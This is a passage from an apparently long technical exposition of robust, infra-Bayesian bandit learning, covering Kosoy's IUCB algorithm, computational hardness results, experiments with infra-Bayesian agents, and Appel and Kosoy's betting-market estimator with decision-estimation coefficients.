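In that case the hypothesis that the chance lies between 0.2 and 0.4 is also true, and its maximin value is −2.4. A learner with low regret on every hypothesis must do about as well as the best maximin value among all the true ones, as *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* points out. If both intervals are in its class, the stallholder can expect to lose little more than 2.4 a day in the long run. If the class also contains the hypothesis that the chance is exactly 0.3, the figure falls to 1.8. Including a vague hypothesis therefore does not weaken the guarantee from a precise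 one, though a larger class may take longer to learn.

With finitely many arms, Exp3 already provides such a guarantee. In every round, the best arm under h* has an expected reward of at least V*, whatever Nature does. Always pulling that arm therefore earns at least T × V* against Nature's actual moves, so a bound on hindsight regret is also a bound on maximin regret. For two arms and 1,000 rounds, Exp3's bound is about 53. Problems with too many arms to try separately need a new method.

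### Traffic lights

Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another from there to the cinema, and a third crosses both. An arm is a choice of how long each light stays red and green. The outcome is the number of trips on each road, and the reward is minus the total time drivers wait at red lights.

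A hypothesis fixes the expected number of trips on the crossing road and the expected total number of leisure trips, but not how the leisure trips divide between beach and cinema. That split may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves, and Nature may change it every day.

Suppose there are 800 leisure trips and 400 trips on the crossing road, and every light has a 60-second cycle. A driver whose light is red for r seconds per cycle stops with probability r/60 and then waits r/2 seconds on average, so the average wait is r²/120 seconds. Drivers on the crossing road pass two lights, which are red when the leisure traffic has green.

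| Red light for beach and cinema traffic | Total wait if everyone goes to the beach | Total wait if everyone goes to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s and 30 s | 12,000 s | 12,000 s |
| 20 s and 40 s | 9,333 s | 17,333 s |

Equal lights are the best choice in the worst case, so the maximin value is −12,000. The city can learn both totals by counting trips, even if the division between beach and cinema never stabilizes.

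A stochastic bandit does not fit this problem because the same lights can lead to different traffic on different days. Exp3 needs a finite list of arms, and its extensions to infinitely many arms need the reward to depend regularly on the arm. Drivers might break that regularity by suddenly changing roads when a red light exceeds some length.

In Kosoy's general linear setting, the true hypothesis is a list of unknown numbers. It allows every distribution whose mean outcome satisfies certain linear equations. Their coefficients depend linearly on the unknown numbers and may vary with the arm in any continuous way. The allowed means form a point, a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat, which ends at the edge of the set of possible outcomes. If there is always only one allowed mean, the problem is an ordinary linear bandit.

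The restriction to equations matters. Kosoy also considers hypotheses that amount to inequalities. Each allows all mean outcomes on one side of a plane through a ball. With such hypotheses in D dimensions, regret can grow about as fast as T^((D − 3)/(D − 1)). For D = 11 this is T^0.8, and the exponent approaches 1 as D increases.

### Learning by optimism

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB ("imprecise upper confidence bound"), adapts a standard stochastic bandit method that pulls the arm with the highest plausible reward.

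1. Keep a set of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out.
2. Find the hypothesis in this set with the highest maximin value, and choose its best arm.
3. Pull that arm until the average outcome is precise enough to narrow the set substantially.
4. Remove the hypotheses that disagree with the average by more than chance can plausibly explain, and return to step 2.

The true hypothesis very probably stays in the set, so the highest maximin value in the set is at least V*. If the average outcome fits the hypothesis in use, the average reward is at least about V*, and the learner has little regret. Nature can therefore cause substantial regret only if the average outcome violates that hypothesis's equations, which lets the learner rule the hypothesis out.

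In the traffic example, the most optimistic hypothesis is the one with the fewest trips. The city sets its lights for that hypothesis. If it then counts more trips than the hypothesis allows, it drops the hypothesis and moves to the next most optimistic one.

If a hypothesis consists of Z numbers and imposes W equations, IUCB's maximin regret is of order

(R/S) × Z² × W^(5/6) × √T,

up to logarithms and a term that hardly grows with T. R and S describe the geometry of the class. The number of arms does not appear, because the learner pulls only arms that are best under some hypothesis. The rate √T is the best possible, since ordinary linear bandits already require it. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* later reduced the factor Z² to Z, with an algorithm that is not computationally efficient.

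### The parameters R and S

S measures how sharply the flats cross the edge of the set of possible outcomes. Suppose this set is a disc of radius 1 and a hypothesis allows the mean outcomes on a line through the disc. Each point on the line outside the disc has a ratio, which is its distance from the disc divided by its distance from the part of the line inside. S is the lowest value this ratio approaches over all such points, arms and hypotheses. S is 1 if every line goes through the centre. For a line at distance d from the centre, the lowest value is √(1 − d²), which is 0.6 for d = 0.8 and 0.14 for d = 0.99.

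Regret can be high when S is small because the learner sees only noisy averages. If a line barely enters the disc, an average outcome can lie very close to the line and still be far from any outcome the hypothesis allows. The reward can then fall well below the hypothesis's maximin value before the data clearly contradict the hypothesis.

R is large if a small change in the unknown numbers can greatly change what a hypothesis allows for some arm, because the learner then needs very precise estimates. Formally, R is the largest length of any hypothesis's vector of numbers, where the unit of length depends on how strongly the numbers affect the equations.

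Kosoy proves that a bound in these terms must include both R and S. In one family of problems, for example, S is 1 and regret grows in proportion to T when R is about T^1.5. In other problems both parameters are small. Suppose a doctor adjusts a patient's medication every month. The chance of one symptom follows a known formula with a constant that is unknown for this patient, a second symptom is unpredictable, and the chance of a third, given the first two, follows similar formulas. Here S is 1 and R is at most 12.

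### Faster learning with a gap

Regret can grow much more slowly if there is a gap between hypotheses. Suppose a mistaken hypothesis leads the optimistic learner to a worse arm. The gap condition requires that, for this arm, every mean outcome the mistaken hypothesis allows is at least a distance g from every mean outcome the true hypothesis allows. Nature then cannot choose outcomes that fit both, so the learner discovers the mistake after a limited number of pulls. The regret is of order (ln T)/g, multiplied by powers of the other parameters. As T grows from 1,000 to a million rounds, ln T doubles, while √T increases about 32-fold.

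But these powers can be high. In a zero-sum game with unknown payoffs, where the players have K₁ and K₂ moves, the bound includes the factor (K₁K₂)^(17/3). With two moves each, this is about 2,600. Even with g = 1 and no other constants or logarithms, the bound would be lower than Exp3's only after about a billion rounds.

### When is the computation feasible?

Kosoy's thesis did not address how long it takes to find the most optimistic hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time learner with regret of order √T, up to logarithms, for a special case. Arms and outcomes are points in two balls, and the reward is linear in both. A hypothesis requires the mean outcome y of arm x to satisfy

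Cy + Bx + d = 0,

where the matrices C and B and the vector d are unknown. The learner also knows a positive lower limit for S.

This learner records which combinations of arm x and mean outcome y have occurred, rather than ruling out hypotheses. It writes each combination as a vector (1, x, y). The equations confine these vectors to an unknown linear subspace. The learner uses an ellipsoid, which starts as a small ball and grows, to approximate the part of the subspace that Nature has used.

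In the simpler version, the learner divides the game into blocks of n rounds and pulls one arm throughout each block. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome for some arm, the learner pulls that arm. Otherwise, it pulls the arm whose worst outcome in the ellipsoid is best. The choice is optimistic because the ellipsoid may leave out bad outcomes that Nature has not yet used. If the average outcome of the block lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner stretches the ellipsoid to include it.

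A block that leaves the ellipsoid unchanged has a regret of about √n at most, because its average reward falls short of V* only by noise of order 1/√n. A block that stretches the ellipsoid may have a regret of order n. But each stretch multiplies the volume of the ellipsoid by at least a constant factor, so there are only about log n such blocks. The total regret is about

n log n + T/√n,

and with n = T^(2/3) it is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms. The learner may never discover the whole flat, but it does not need to know about bad outcomes that Nature never uses.

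The faster version ends a block as soon as the average outcome is clearly outside the ellipsoid. It also considers every possible outcome when it scores an arm, but adds a penalty for outcomes far outside the ellipsoid so that they count for less. With a penalty of size λ, a block of n rounds has regret of about λ + n/λ. There are about log T blocks, so the total regret is about λ log T + T/λ. Setting λ = √T gives the √T rate. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes.

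The learner chooses an arm by maximizing a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to turn the minimum into a maximum, which gives a quadratic problem with at most nine quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. A known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time.

Small generalizations make learning NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time learner exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Any one of three changes is enough:

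- The outcomes form a simplex, as the probability distributions over a finite list do.
- The arms form a polytope, such as a cube.
- The matrix C may depend on the arm.

Kosoy's linear setting allows the third change, so a polynomial-time learner for the whole of that setting is unlikely to exist.

The proof for the cube uses the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Each point i corresponds to one coordinate xᵢ of the arm, between −1 and 1. Kosoy and Pathak construct a hypothesis under which an arm's worst-case reward increases with the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all linked pairs. The sum is largest at a corner of the cube, where every coordinate is −1 or 1. These two values divide the points into two groups, and the sum is four times the number of links between the groups. Finding the best arm is therefore as hard as finding the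 best division, even if the learner knows the true hypothesis.

Learning is at least as hard as finding the best arm when the hypothesis is known. Given an efficient learner, someone who knew the hypothesis could run the learner against a simulated Nature that always picks the worst outcome. If the learner's regret is low, most of the arms it pulls are nearly optimal, so the arm from a randomly chosen round is probably a good solution. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a hypothesis class for which finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

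### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a working agent for small problems and tested it on simulated tasks. The agent can average over some uncertainties with a prior, as a Bayesian would, and assume the worst about others. When it used a prior for all its uncertainty, its results on four bandits matched a Bayesian agent's exactly.

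In one experiment, the first of two arms pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities may change in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one pair of probabilities. Some of these agents choose the first arm and may average only 0.3. The comparison is weak because, as they acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

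Another test used Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts 10 units in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may also take an open box that contains 1 unit. The infra-Bayesian agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It took only the closed box when the predictor was right more than 55 per cent of the time, which is the best policy.

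The main learning experiment had two arms that paid 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In a risky world, the arm with the higher probability could also cause a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worst about whether it was. Regret was measured against the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

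| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

These figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the dangerous arm. A Bayesian agent that wrongly thinks the world is safe keeps pulling that arm until a catastrophe occurs. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 63 per cent, close to the observed 65 per cent. Given the wrong prior, Bayesian agents that used Thompson sampling did only slightly better, with a median regret of 595.2.

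The infra-Bayesian agent does as well in risky worlds as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, but much worse in safe ones. Its regret of 40 in safe worlds equals the regret from pulling the 0.3 arm in all 100 rounds. It never finds out that the world is safe because it avoids the arm that could show this.

A learner with a maximin regret bound of order √T would behave differently if the safe world were one of its hypotheses. That hypothesis has a maximin value of 0.7 per round, so in a long enough run the learner would have to pull the better arm most of the time. The experiment therefore tests worst-case evaluation more than it tests the learning guarantee, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows linearly.

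### The hot-stove objection

A maximin regret bound requires little of the learner when events turn out better than its hypotheses guarantee. Suppose that in the first example every observation of 1 now adds 10 to the learner's loss, whichever action it takes, while Y still adds 1. Each hypothesis now gives an interval for the chance of a 1, which is the same for both actions.

If the interval runs from 0 to 1, the worst case is a 1 in every round, so the benchmark is a loss of 10 per round. If the observations alternate, a learner who always plays Y loses an average of 6 per round, well below the benchmark. Nature could keep the pattern going to make the foolish learner play Y, but would have to give up losses of 10 to cause losses of 1. The foolish rule's regret is therefore again below 2.2 on every hypothesis in the class.

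More detailed hypotheses can help, even if they are incomplete. Suppose the learner plays Y as long as the 1s occur in exactly the square-free rounds, which make up about 61 per cent of all rounds. Suppose also that one hypothesis is only that every round divisible by 4 or 9 shows a 0, which leaves two-thirds of the rounds open. Under this hypothesis, a learner who always plays X loses at most 6.67 per round on average. On the square-free sequence, the learner who plays Y loses an average of 6.08 per round from the 1s and 1 from playing Y, for a total of 7.08. Its regret grows by 0.41 per round, so a learner with low regret on this hypothesis cannot behave this way.

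The hot-stove objection concerns good luck that no hypothesis explains. Suppose a person has learned that touching a stove always adds 1 to their loss. Other events, which they cannot predict, could add up to 10 a day but in fact add only 3. If the person touches the stove every day, they lose 4 a day, which is less than the benchmark of 10. The regret bound therefore permits them to keep touching the stove, even though they know it increases their loss.

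One proposed solution adds hypotheses that limit the average loss from other events, but it is hard to choose the period to average over. A limit for every 100 rounds becomes false if good and bad spells keep getting longer. A limit for the learner's whole life of T rounds would make the hypothesis depend on T, and such hypotheses can be impossible to test in time. For example, the learner would have to spend half its life touching the stove to test the hypothesis that the stove burns T/2 times and then turns things into gold.

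Kosoy agrees that the bound does not rule out touching the stove, but replies that natural algorithms with such bounds would not touch it without a reason. An optimistic learner follows the best policy of some hypothesis that still fits the data, so it would touch the stove only if such a hypothesis implied a benefit. If the hypothesis class is rich enough, there may always be one that does, so Kosoy suggests that occasional further tests may be unavoidable.

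This reply relies on how particular algorithms work, and other algorithms could satisfy the same bound and still return to the stove for no reason. Kosoy considered a stronger requirement, that the learner converge to an especially careful optimal policy for the true hypothesis. It fails as a general requirement because two hypotheses can be true at once without sharing an optimal policy.

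## How does a betting market yield infra-Bayesian regret bounds?

The robust learners in the last section each relied on the geometry of a particular class of hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* gives a method for robust bandits in general. An estimator predicts the outcome of every arm by running an imaginary betting market, in which each hypothesis has its own bettor. A decision rule then uses the predictions to choose an arm. The regret bound depends on the market's accuracy and on the problem's difficulty, as measured by a decision-estimation coefficient.

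### The decision-estimation coefficient

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021), by Dylan Foster and three coauthors, introduced this coefficient for problems in which each hypothesis gives every arm a single outcome distribution. Rounds in which the learner gains a lot of information can add only limited regret, because there cannot be many of them. The coefficient therefore measures the regret that a learner must accept while gaining little information.

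The measure of information is the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions μ and ν,

D²(μ, ν) = 1 − Σ √(μ(y)ν(y)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no outcome in common. For a 50 and a 60 per cent chance of rain it is about 0.005, and telling the two apart takes roughly 1/0.005 = 200 days of weather.

Let g be the learner's current estimate of each arm's outcome distribution, and let p be the probabilities with which it picks an arm x. Let v(x, h) be the expected reward of arm x under hypothesis h, and V(h) the highest expected reward of any arm. In the version of Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, the coefficient is

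min over p of max over h of E[V(h) − v(x, h)],

where the maximum covers only hypotheses with E[D²(g(x), h(x))] ≤ ε². This is again a game against Nature. The learner chooses p, and the opponent chooses the worst hypothesis that the learner could barely distinguish from its estimate.

Suppose g gives each of K arms a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, while each hypothesis raises that probability slightly, by Δ, for one arm. For that arm, D² is about Δ²/2. By symmetry, the learner does best by pulling all arms equally often, so the average D² is Δ²/(2K), and the opponent can use any Δ up to ε√(2K). The regret is nearly Δ if K is large, so the coefficient is about ε√(2K). With ε = 1/√T, the total over T rounds is about √(2KT), which is the bandit rate again.

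A lock with N combinations is much harder. Under g, no combination opens it, while under each hypothesis exactly one does, for a reward of 1. Whatever p is, there is at least one combination that the learner tries with probability at most 1/N. The hypothesis that this combination is correct has an average D² of at most 1/N and a regret of at least 1 − 1/N. The coefficient is therefore close to 1 whenever ε is at least 1/√N, so with ε = 1/√T the learner gets almost nothing until T exceeds N.

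Foster and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, no learner can guarantee regret below T times the coefficient at ε = 1/√T. With N hypotheses, some learner achieves regret of T times the coefficient at ε = √(ln N/T). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that the coefficient also determines how much the algorithm should explore.

### Three changes for robust models

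A robust model gives each arm a credal set, so Appel and Kosoy replace the distance between two distributions with a one-sided distance, D²(g(x) → h(x)), from the estimate to the nearest member of the set. An estimate of 0.5 for the chance of rain has distance zero from the hypothesis that the chance is between 0.3 and 0.6, because the hypothesis allows 0.5. If the estimate is itself a set, the distance is the largest one from any of its members to the hypothesis. If the estimate is the interval from 0.3 to 0.6 and the hypothesis is that the chance is exactly 0.5, the distance is positive, about 0.021, because the hypothesis rules out 0.3.

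They also judge the learner's reward by the estimate g instead of by h. This makes little difference with single distributions, since a hypothesis that is hard to distinguish from g implies nearly the same rewards, but with credal sets the worst case under h may be far below the reward the learner receives. Regret depends on the actual rewards, which the learner cannot know in advance, so the estimate stands in for them.

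The remaining change softens the cutoff at ε². The opponent now gives each hypothesis a weight w(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. The result is the "fuzzy" coefficient,

min over p of max over w of Σ w(h) E[V(h) − v(x, g)],

where the weights must satisfy Σ w(h) E[D²(g(x) → h(x))] ≤ ε². A hypothesis at a squared distance of 2ε² can have a weight of 1/2, so half its regret counts. At 100ε², one per cent counts. If the coefficient is d, the learner's p therefore keeps the regret under each hypothesis to at most

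d × max(1, E[D²]/ε²).

With a sharp cutoff, Appel and Kosoy could not bound the regret under hypotheses beyond it.

### The market

The estimator is called RUE, the robust universal estimator. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and N hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a bettor that starts with 1/(2N), so together these bettors hold half of the total wealth of 1. A pessimistic bettor, which bets that rewards will be lower than the market predicts, starts with almost all of the other half. The tiny remainder goes to a bettor that always favours the uniform distribution, which keeps every price above zero. Each round has three steps.

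1. For every arm, RUE sets prices g, which form a probability distribution over the outcomes. It chooses the prices that minimize the average of 2D²(g → h) over the hypotheses, weighted by their bettors' wealth, plus a small term for the pessimistic bettor.
2. The learner pulls an arm and sees the outcome y.
3. RUE multiplies the wealth of each hypothesis's bettor by √(μ(y)/g(y)) + D²(g → h), where μ is the member of the hypothesis's credal set closest to g.

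If the prices lie in the credal set, μ equals g and the factor is 1. The bettor for a vague hypothesis therefore bets only when the prices contradict that hypothesis.

For example, suppose only two bettors take part, with equal wealth. Bettor A hypothesizes that the chance of rain is at most 0.3, and bettor B that it is at least 0.6. The price that minimizes their average disagreement is 0.448.

| | Wealth of A | Wealth of B | Total |
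|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bet | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| After rain | 0.415 | 0.585 | 1 |
| After sun | 0.569 | 0.431 | 1 |

After a rainy day the next price is 0.474, because B now has more influence.

The total stays the same because the prices minimize disagreement. If RUE shifted the prices slightly away from outcome y, each bettor's term would change at a rate one less than its factor for y. Where disagreement is at its minimum, the weighted average of these rates is zero, so the weighted average of the factors is 1 for every y. The idea resembles defensive forecasting, in which Forecaster picks a price at which Skeptic cannot gain.

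The update also resembles exponential weights with log loss, which would multiply a bettor's wealth by μ(y)/g(y), but the square root in the update makes the bets smaller. In the example, exponential weights would set the price at 0.45 and, after rain, multiply the two bettors' wealth by 0.67 and 1.33 instead of 0.83 and 1.17.

### Why the prices become accurate

Suppose that h is true, so that Nature's distribution θ always lies in h's credal set. The proof follows 1 divided by the wealth of h's bettor. In each round, this inverse wealth changes by an expected factor of at most

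E[√(g(y)/μ(y))] with y drawn from θ,

since dropping the D² term from the bettor's factor can only make the inverse larger. The credal set is convex and μ is its closest member to g, so moving from μ towards θ cannot reduce the distance to g. Written as a derivative, this means that the expectation is at most what it would be if y came from μ. In that case it would be Σ √(g(y)μ(y)), which is 1 − D².

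The inverse wealth therefore shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − D² or less in each round. It starts at 2N and cannot fall below 1, because no bettor can own more than everything. If it is multiplied by exp(sum of all D² so far), the product does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the product stays below 2N/δ with probability at least 1 − δ, so

sum of D²(g → h) over all rounds ≤ ln(2N/δ),

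where each term is an average over the learner's random choice of arm. A larger sum would require a bettor with more than the total wealth.

For 100 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this inaccuracy bound is ln 20,000, or about 9.9, however many rounds there are. If the price of rain is 0.5 and a true hypothesis puts the chance at 0.6 or more, the inaccuracy is at least about 0.005 per round. So the market can make this mistake at most about 2,000 times.

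When the class is infinite, RUE uses a finite list of hypotheses such that every hypothesis in the class is close to one on the list. The true hypothesis may not be on the list, and its closest neighbour there may be slightly false. Appel and Kosoy therefore enlarge each listed credal set to include all nearby distributions, which makes the enlarged neighbour true. They could not do this if each hypothesis had to be a single distribution. For a finite-dimensional class, the inaccuracy bound grows with the dimension times ln T.

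### The pessimistic bettor

Accuracy in this one-sided sense is not enough for good decisions. Suppose an arm always pays 0.8 and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The hypothesis that the arm pays at least 0.7 is true, and the prediction is consistent with it, so the inaccuracy is zero and the hypothesis's bettor never bets. If a second arm always pays 0.85, a learner who trusts the market prefers the first arm and loses 0.05 per round, or 500 over 10,000 rounds.

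The pessimistic bettor prevents this. In each round, RUE multiplies its wealth by

1 + c × (predicted reward − actual reward),

where c is √(ln 2/T), or 0.0083 for 10,000 rounds. In the example the factor is 1.00083, and a bettor who started with half the total wealth would own all of it after 833 rounds. The market must therefore lower its prediction before then. Its prices respond because the pessimistic bettor's term in the minimization is c times the predicted reward.

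The bound on overestimated reward uses the inequality ln(1 + u) ≥ u − u², as in the betting proof of the strong law. The bettor can at most double its wealth, so

c × (total overestimate) − c²T ≤ ln 2.

Dividing by c gives a total overestimate of at most 2√(T ln 2), or 167 for 10,000 rounds. This total compares predictions with actual rewards. A bound relative to expected rewards must also allow for luck, which adds √(2T ln(1/δ)), or 303 for δ = 0.01. The optimism bound is therefore about 470, or 0.047 per round, and it holds with probability at least 0.99. Unlike the inaccuracy bound, it grows with T, but only as √T.

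### From estimates to actions

The decision rule is a version of E2D ("estimations to decisions"), an algorithm introduced in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*. Let β be the inaccuracy bound and set ε² = β/T. In each round, the learner takes these steps.

1. Get the current estimate g from RUE.
2. Find the probabilities p that attain the minimum in the fuzzy coefficient for g, and draw an arm from p.
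3. Report the outcome to RUE, and drop every hypothesis whose total inaccuracy has exceeded β.

To bound the regret, Appel and Kosoy split it into two parts. One is the gap between the true maximin value V(h) and the reward that the market predicts. The other is the gap between the predicted and the actual reward, which adds up to at most the optimism bound α. If d is the largest fuzzy coefficient for any estimate, the first gap in each round is at most d × (1 + E[D²]/ε²). The D² terms add up to at most β, so over all rounds the total is at most d × (T + β/ε²) = 2dT. Allowing for a probability of δ that each of the two bounds fails,

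maximin regret ≤ 2dT + α + 2δT.

With 100 hypotheses, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, ε is 0.031 and the bound is 20,000d + 670. If d equaled ε, the bound would be about 1,300. Exp3 guarantees regret of at most 679 for ten arms over the same number of rounds, so the market is a poor choice for small problems. It becomes useful when there are too many arms to try separately.

### Linear bandits and robust Markov decision processes

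For robust linear bandits, E2D with RUE replaces the factor of Z² in IUCB's regret bound with Z, where Z is the number of unknown numbers in a hypothesis. With ten unknown numbers, the bound is ten times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms. The factor of Z is the product of two square roots. The fuzzy coefficient is of order √Z × ε, up to a logarithm and the other parameters, and ε is about √(Z ln T/T) because the inaccuracy bound is of order Z ln T. The regret bound for ordinary linear bandits is also linear in the dimension.

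The other application is to robust Markov decision processes. In an ordinary Markov decision process, each action in each state has a fixed probability distribution over rewards and next states. A robust one replaces that distribution with a credal set, and Nature may choose any member of the set. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe how objects move, but the people around the robot are harder to predict and may react to its earlier actions.

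This becomes a bandit problem if each episode of H steps counts as one round. An arm is a policy for the whole episode, and an outcome is the full record of states, actions and rewards. The class of all such processes is too large for RUE, so simpler hypotheses take its place. Each specifies a recommended action for every step and state, and constrains only that action. The action's reward plus a score for the next state must be at least a given number on average. If the score is the reward that the learner can guarantee from the next state on, such a hypothesis keeps everything about the full process that matters for its maximin value.

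For m states and k actions, the regret over T episodes is of order H√(m³kT), up to logarithms, if Nature can always keep the expected reward of an episode to 1. On the same reward scale, the bound from Tian and colleagues grows as T^(2/3) and is of order H(mkT²)^(1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds m⁷k, which is 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions.

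Appel and Kosoy describe Tian and colleagues' Markov games as a special case of their own setting. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, object that the benchmarks differ. In the robust process, Nature may respond to the action the learner has just taken, so the benchmark is what the learner can guarantee when Nature sees its action first. In games like matching pennies, a player can guarantee more by choosing at random and keeping the choice hidden until the opponent has moved. A regret bound against the robust benchmark therefore does not imply one against the value of the game with simultaneous moves.

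Liu and colleagues prove a √T rate for games with simultaneous moves and explain why a method that learns separately in each state can be limited to a T^(2/3) rate. Suppose the loss in a state is 0 for the first 990,000 episodes and 1 in each of the last 10,000. A running average for that state is only 0.01 at the end. The part of the learner that chooses the earlier move therefore receives estimates that add up to about 50, when the true losses add up to 10,000. Giving recent episodes more weight reduces this lag but makes the estimates noisier. Their method avoids the problem by weighing complete tables of future losses for all states against one another.

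### A looser lower bound

Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound in terms of the fuzzy coefficient, but it does not match the upper bound. The table omits logarithms and the regret due to estimation.

| Fuzzy coefficient shrinks as | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | none |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

For hypotheses with single distributions, Foster and colleagues' upper and lower bounds have the same powers of T. The robust bounds still separate problems where a learner can guarantee regret of order T^q for some q below 1 from problems where it cannot. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no learner can guarantee such a rate. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, E2D achieves such a rate, provided an estimator exists whose inaccuracy and optimism grow more slowly than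 T.

These results concern how much data a learner needs, not how long it must compute. RUE must track every bettor's wealth, and E2D must solve a minimax problem over all arms and hypotheses in every round. For a linear bandit with ten unknown numbers and R = S = 1, the bound on the number of bettors is about 10³⁹, even if neighbouring hypotheses may be up to 0.1 apart in Hellinger distance. Liu and colleagues' method has a similar problem, because the number of tables grows exponentially with the number of states. It is unknown whether any polynomial-time learner achieves the √T rate for robust Markov decision processes. Kosoy and Pathak suggest that their ellipsoid techniques might help in Appel and Kosoy's setting, but have not shown that they do.

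### Where the market idea came from

Appel and Kosoy credit the market to three earlier works. One is the 2005 paper on defensive forecasting. Another is a version of what is now often called Garrabrant induction, which *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) developed for uncertainty about mathematics. Standard probability theory does not allow such uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A person who has not calculated the digit needs to assign it a different probability.

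Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probability of a statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. They require that no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If distant digits of π are hard to predict, the price of shares in "this digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents, since a trader could otherwise keep buying or selling them at a profit. They construct an algorithm that meets this requirement, but call it "ultimately impractical". Its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor rates of convergence, and it does not make decisions.

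The third work, Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), applied the market to observations. It considered an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before it. The other bits may follow no pattern, so a forecaster cannot expect to learn the full distribution, but it should learn the repetition. An incomplete model is a convex set of distributions over whole sequences, such as all those where the repetition holds. Each incomplete model has gamblers who profit if it is true and the forecasts contradict it. The forecaster sets prices at which the gamblers as a group cannot gain. For any countable list of incomplete models that meet some technical conditions, the forecasts almost surely converge to every true model on the list, even if Nature responds to the forecasts.

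Kosoy used a fixed-point theorem to show that suitable prices exist, but the result gives no rate of convergence for the forecasts. RUE finds its prices by minimizing a convex function, and its inaccuracy bound limits the total error. However, RUE predicts one round at a time, whereas Kosoy's forecasts cover the whole future sequence.

A Bayesian mixture that includes every computable distribution can still fail to learn a computable rule that applies to only some of the observations. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites this result from Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, then studies a mixture with access to a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The paper proves that this mixture does converge to incomplete models that consist of computable upper and lower limits on probabilities, and it bounds the total squared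 error in terms of a description of those limits.

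## How do the guarantees compare on one and the same problem?

One small game shows how regret bounds, betting tests and infra-Bayesian bounds differ. Each round has a hidden bit. The player bets on 0, bets on 1 or abstains, and then sees the bit. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong bet pays 0 and abstaining pays 0.6. In even-numbered rounds the bit is 1 with probability at least 0.7, whatever happened before. The player knows nothing about the bits in odd-numbered rounds.

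### Three promises for one game

A player who trusts the bound of 0.7 can immediately calculate a maximin value of 0.65 per round, averaged over even and odd rounds. In an even round, the player bets on 1, because the expected payoff is at least 0.7 and abstaining pays only 0.6. In an odd round, the player abstains, because Nature can make any predictable bet lose and a bet chosen by tossing a coin pays only 0.5 on average.

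A learner with low hindsight regret does not need the bound of 0.7. Its experts can be the nine parity rules, each of which fixes one of the three actions for even rounds and one for odd rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, exponential weights has an expected regret of at most √(5,000 × ln 9) ≈ 105 against the best of these rules, or about 0.01 per round.

Suppose each even bit is 1 with probability exactly 0.7 and every odd bit is 1. The best parity rule always bets on 1 and earns 0.85 per round, so the hindsight learner earns at least 0.84. A robust learner whose only hypothesis is the original one can abstain in every odd round and earn 0.65 with no maximin regret. If its class also contains the hypothesis that odd bits are always 1, it must earn about 0.85 to have low maximin regret, because regret is measured against the highest maximin value among the true hypotheses.

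Adding hypotheses does not always close the gap. Suppose the odd bits are 1 for the first 85 per cent of the game and 0 after that. Always betting on 1 earns 0.775 per round, and the hindsight learner comes within 0.01 of this. But a hypothesis must hold in every round, so any hypothesis that keeps the chance of a 1 in odd rounds within a fixed interval is false here, unless the interval runs from 0 to 1. If the robust learner has only such hypotheses, its guarantee remains 0.65.

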